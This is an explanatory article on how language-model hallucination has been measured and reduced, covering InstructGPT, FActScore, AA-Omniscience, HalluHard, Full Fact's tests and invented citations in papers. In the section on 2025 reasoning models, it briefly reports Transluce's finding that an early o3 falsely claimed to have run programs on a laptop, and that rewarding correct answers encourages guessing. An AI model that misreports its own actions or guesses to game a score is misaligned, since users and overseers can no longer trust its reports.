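### What InstructGPT learned from human raters

OpenAI took a different approach with InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that it fine-tuned with the help of contractors. Ouyang and colleagues described the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022):

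1. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 trains on these examples.
2. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and contractors rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to give a higher score r to the answer that people preferred.
3. The language model trains to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1.

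In step 2, the loss for one pair of answers is −ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the preferred answer, r₂ is the score of the other, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

Raters then looked for invented content in tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summaries. The models had no search, and raters counted anything not in the input as an error, even if it was true. Invented content appeared in 41 percent of GPT-3's outputs and 21 percent of InstructGPT's. The two models have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the difference.

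OpenAI's announcement gave rates of 41 percent for GPT-3, 8 percent after the first step alone, which was training on example answers, and 17 percent after all three steps. The examples therefore lowered the rate, and training on rankings raised it again somewhat, possibly because raters liked fuller answers. On TruthfulQA, the examples didn't help, but the rankings nearly doubled the score.

Contractors who rank answers can reward accuracy only if they notice it. A contractor who doesn't look up Conti will rank a fluent answer with "Rome" as highly as one with "Florence".

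### FActScore and ChatGPT's biographies

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, came out of similar training. Its answers ran to several sentences that mixed true and false details, so a single mark for the whole answer would have been misleading. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, marked smaller units instead:

1. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from the famous to the obscure.
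2. They gave each system the prompt "Tell me a bio of" with a name, and set aside the answers that declined.
3. InstructGPT split each biography into atomic facts, short sentences with one piece of information each, and a person corrected the split.
4. Another person marked each fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant.

A biography's score is the share of its facts that are supported, and the system's FActScore is the average score of the biographies it wrote. "Conti was an Italian composer who was born in Rome and worked in Vienna" contains four atomic facts: he was Italian, he was a composer, he was born in Rome, and he worked in Vienna. Three are supported, so the sentence scores 75 percent. It would score zero if it were checked as a whole. Forty percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

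The table shows results for three systems. The last two columns give the published shares, rescaled to count only the biographies each system wrote.

| System | Search | Declined | FActScore | Not supported | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | no | 0.5% | 42.5% | 43% | 14% |
| ChatGPT | no | 14.2% | 58.3% | 32% | 10% |
| PerplexityAI | yes | 9.3% | 71.5% | 12% | 16% |

ChatGPT's FActScore was 58 percent. About a third of its facts lacked support, and another tenth had nothing to do with the person or depended on an earlier unsupported fact. The other 42 percent was therefore not all false, though it is often read that way. The distinction matters more for PerplexityAI, a search engine combined with a language model, because much of its lost score came from copying irrelevant search results. Its FActScore was only 13 points higher than ChatGPT's, but its share of unsupported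 facts was less than half as large.

ChatGPT's score fell from 80 percent for the best-known people to 16 percent for the most obscure, as the tests on rare facts would suggest. The later parts of a biography were also less accurate than the opening, which usually gives the person's nationality and profession. FActScore doesn't measure how much a biography leaves out, so one that said only "Conti was a composer" would score 100 percent.

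Human marking cost about \$4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version that estimated a system's score with an error of less than 2 percent. They ran it on 6,500 biographies by 13 models, all now obsolete. In a later test by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o's biographies were 90 to 95 percent accurate. This suggests a large improvement, but the two groups used different checkers, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

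### Errors that remain with the document in hand

PerplexityAI could have scored 100 percent by copying each person's Wikipedia page. Min and colleagues looked for the cause of 30 of its unsupported facts. In 13 cases, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the output. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker had been Pitcher of the Year, when he had been Pitcher of the Week. In seven cases, nothing on the page indicated that the claim was true, as when PerplexityAI named a film that was missing from an actor's list. Five were opinions, often copied from a quotation as if they were facts. One came from a search error that produced irrelevant text, one from a mistake in Wikipedia, and three from mistakes by the annotators.

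In one case, PerplexityAI said that the politician William Waldegrave, who was born in 1946, was a grandson of King James II, who died in 1701. Wikipedia's article mentions an 18th-century diplomat called James Waldegrave, whose grandfather was James II. The system took the names from the right sentence but attached the king to the wrong Waldegrave. The 2017 summariser made a similar mistake when it wrote that the Bosnian Muslims, rather than their return, had been postponed.

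Search didn't remove the disadvantage of obscure people either. PerplexityAI's score was half as high for the least famous people as for the most famous. Kandpal and colleagues had found that supplying a document largely solved the problem for short quiz questions. But a biography needs dozens of facts, and the search has to find pages about the right person.

PerplexityAI also gave references for its statements, but Min and colleagues found that the references had little to do with whether a statement was right. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* reports a similar problem in medicine. It describes a test of five models with 1,200 medical questions, in which a statement counted as an error if none of the sources given with it supported it. Four of the models had no search and often gave web addresses that didn't exist. GPT-4 with search didn't do this, but up to 30 percent of its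 statements still lacked support in the pages it cited, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

### More false answers from reasoning models in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. They were better at mathematics and programming than their 2024 predecessor, o1. In OpenAI's safety tests, however, they had higher hallucination rates than o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures that the models answered from memory.

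| Model | Right | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI attributed o3's results to its making more claims overall, both right and wrong. The figures fit this. The shares of right and wrong answers add up to 63 percent for o1 and 92 percent for o3, so o1 apparently declined over a third of the questions and o3 under a tenth. For o4-mini, OpenAI pointed to size, since smaller models have less knowledge of the world. It added that the cause needed more research.

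Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, offered two further explanations after testing an early version of o3, which had generated false claims of running programs on a laptop. The first is that developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers, which encourages guessing, as do the accuracy tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised. The second is that o3's earlier reasoning was no longer in its input when a user asked how it had found an answer, so any description it generated of its method was a reconstruction.

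The rise didn't continue. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that the model's answers, with reasoning and web search on, were about 80 percent less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. OpenAI measured this itself, on typical ChatGPT questions. The result can't be compared with the PersonQA figures, which were measured without search and on questions that aren't typical of ChatGPT use.

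### AA-Omniscience and the value of declining

A test that counts only right answers would rank o3 above o1. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published a test that subtracts the wrong ones. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, among them law, health and software engineering. The index runs from −100 to +100:

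index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

On this index, a correct answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero. By the reasoning of Kalai and colleagues, a model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50 percent sure. On PersonQA, o1 would have scored 31 and o3 would have scored 26.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version, also gives a separate hallucination rate:

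hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + answers that decline)

The denominator leaves out the right answers, so the rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have admitted that it didn't know. Two hypothetical models, each asked 1,000 questions, show how the figures relate.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
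| Model A | 600 | 360 | 40 | 24 | 90% |
| Model B | 450 | 110 | 440 | 34 | 20% |

Model A has 150 more right answers but scores ten points lower, because it guesses almost every time. Of the 960 answers it gave, 360 were wrong, or 37.5 percent, so its hallucination rate of 90 percent is not the share of its answers that were false.

The first real results looked much like Model A's. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points. It answered 53 percent of the questions correctly, more than any other model, but had a hallucination rate of 88 percent. Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that Anthropic's models ranked well because of their low hallucination rates, and OpenAI's and xAI's because of their accuracy.

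Google's next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is the clearest case of a model improving without answering more questions correctly. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that its hallucination rate fell by 38 points. A results page by Artificial Analysis from that period lists its accuracy as 55 percent, against 56 for Gemini 3 Pro. Yet its index score was about 33, 20 points above Gemini 3 Pro's initial score. The improvement may not carry over to other work, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did even worse than Gemini 3 Pro in The Decoder's own fact-checking test.

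The opposite happened with two models from Anthropic. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2 percent of the questions correctly and Claude Fable 5 answered 65.4 percent, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). But Fable 5.1 also answered more of the questions it should have declined to answer, with a hallucination rate of 72.6 percent against 63.6 percent. Both models score 43 points by the formula because the additional right and wrong answers cancel out.

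Among models whose parameter counts are public, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a strong relationship between size and accuracy on this test. The hallucination rate doesn't seem to depend on size in the same way, since Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, had one of the lowest rates at 25 percent. Larger models answer more questions correctly, but whether a model declines the questions it can't answer depends on how its developers trained it after its initial training.

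### Gemini 4 Carbon and version 1.1

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others. Most models score lower on the new version, 1.1, than on the original even though the models haven't changed, so results from the two versions aren't comparable. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, released soon afterwards, leads with 54 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

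Fable 5.1 still has the most right answers. The formulas make it possible to work out how Carbon overtook it (shares of all questions, rounded):

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |

Carbon's accuracy is nine points lower than Fable 5.1's, but its rate of wrong answers is also about 17 points lower. The better choice depends on how much harm an error would do. Someone who checks every answer anyway may prefer Fable 5.1, while someone who copies answers into a medical file should prefer Carbon.

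The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) also calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Gemini 4 Argon, released a few weeks earlier, has a hallucination rate of only 4 percent. Argon isn't among the top three on the index, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

These are answers to short, difficult questions in specialist fields. The test is meant to measure recall, so web search was presumably off, though Artificial Analysis's results page doesn't state the setting. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the scores, because the average difference between scores on the published questions and the secret ones was 0.2 points across 86 models.

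In its overall ranking of models, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives a weight of 10 percent to accuracy on this test and 5 percent to avoiding hallucination. As a result, wrong guesses now lower a model's overall score.

### Leaving out only the doubtful facts

Declining a whole question wastes whatever the model does know. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, tried to make a model drop only the doubtful parts of a biography. They used Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and proceeded as follows:

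1. The model writes biographies of 500 people, and GPT-4 splits them into atomic facts.
2. The model sees each fact with the question whether it is true or false. The probability it gives to "True" serves as its confidence.
3. A program removes the least confident facts one at a time until the rest reaches a target, such as 90 percent of facts supported by Wikipedia.
4. The model trains on the shortened biographies together with their targets.

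They then tested it on 183 other people without search, and counted the biographies that met the target on FActScore's automatic check.

| Target | No instruction | Instruction only | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of facts supported | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

Telling the untrained model to include only what it was confident of didn't help. Training helped, but even at the strictest setting, three in four biographies contained something that Wikipedia didn't support.

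The trained model met the 100 percent target more often than the 90 percent one, probably because a biography cut down to a few safe facts can easily be completely accurate. Gong and colleagues report that, at the same accuracy, their method gave more supported information than the alternatives. The method relies on the model's confidence being a good guide to the truth, but a small model will also be confident about some popular errors.

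### HalluHard with and without web search

Most uses of a chatbot don't consist of short questions with one answer each. Fan and colleagues published HalluHard in February 2026 to test longer conversations. It has 950 opening questions about court cases, medical guidelines, research and programming, with follow-up questions after each answer. The model must cite sources for its factual claims. A program then searches for each source, reads it (including PDF files) and judges whether it supports the claim.

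On questions that Fan and colleagues had chosen to be hard, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, but about 30 percent of its claims still failed the check. Without search, about 60 percent of the same model's claims failed.

The definition of an error here is much broader than on AA-Omniscience and includes true statements that the cited page doesn't support. The rate therefore can't be compared with the share of wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues found for Opus 4.5 on short questions. Anthropic has also replaced Opus 4.5 several times since.

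Fan and colleagues distinguish between citing sources that don't exist and citing real sources that don't contain the claim. Search mostly prevents the first error, since a model that has just opened a page can copy its address. The second was still common, as it had been for GPT-4 with search two years earlier. It is also harder for a reader to notice, because finding a dead link takes a second, while checking a claim attributed to a court judgment may take an hour of reading.

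### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact wanted to know how chatbots handle the questions ordinary citizens ask, rather than questions from specialists like those in HalluHard. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its fact-checkers put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People marked the answers against reference answers for factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic questions.

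Full Fact described the results as mixed. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions, so the imitative falsehoods that TruthfulQA tests for did not appear on these subjects.

Some chatbots presented outdated figures or policies as current. Others gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones. Such an answer is correct for most people who ask, so the error is easy to miss, but it may harm someone in Belfast who relies on it. If a chatbot that could search the web gave an outdated answer, it either didn't search or didn't compare the dates of what it found.

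Repeating the questions daily revealed errors that a single round would have missed. In a handful of cases a chatbot's answer changed over time, and one chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer. A user who asks only once can't tell whether the answer would be different on another day. The test used only 22 questions, so the results can't provide a general error rate for any chatbot.

### Invented references in answers and in published papers

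Invented references are the one kind of hallucination that almost anyone can check, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews and looked for every work it cited. With GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, 55 percent of the works didn't exist. Progress still seemed slow in 2025, when the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers complained in Nature's *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?* that GPT's "I don't know" answers were "not frequent enough".

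Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the experiment with the original prompts. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some other models still did. Turner (2026), in a blog post on the analysis also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, puts the best models at or close to zero invented references. Queen and Zou, both at Stanford, posted their work online on 2 November 2026 without peer review, which Nature also reported, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*.

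The reference test was one of 50 published findings that Queen and Zou repeated on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They call a finding expired when the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. By that definition, the rate of invented references could still be as high as 11 percent after the finding had expired. Forty-four percent of the findings had expired, but hallucinations in specialised fields and invented names of software packages had only weakened. If the newer models could search while answering, part of the decline in invented references would come from looking references up rather than from better recall or more caution.

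Invented references in published papers have multiplied. Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four large databases. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that fabricated references rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in the first weeks of 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that a second study by the Columbia group, on science, engineering and computing, found fake references in one in 435 papers in early 2026, up from one in 1,600 in 2023.

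Researchers agree on the trend in invented references but differ widely on the number. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimated 146,932 for 2025. Topaz's team found 4,046 in just over three years, in about as many papers. The two audits covered different collections and counted in different ways, and their totals differ 36-fold, so neither is a good measure of the damage.

Both audits are consistent with the Stanford result, because they measure different things. The number of false references in print depends on how often a model errs, but also on how many people write with language models, which models they use and whether they check the output. Topaz suggested that older models may have caused some of the increase. Journals also take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so papers published in early 2026 mostly reflect the models of 2025. By the time of the biomedical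 audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers.
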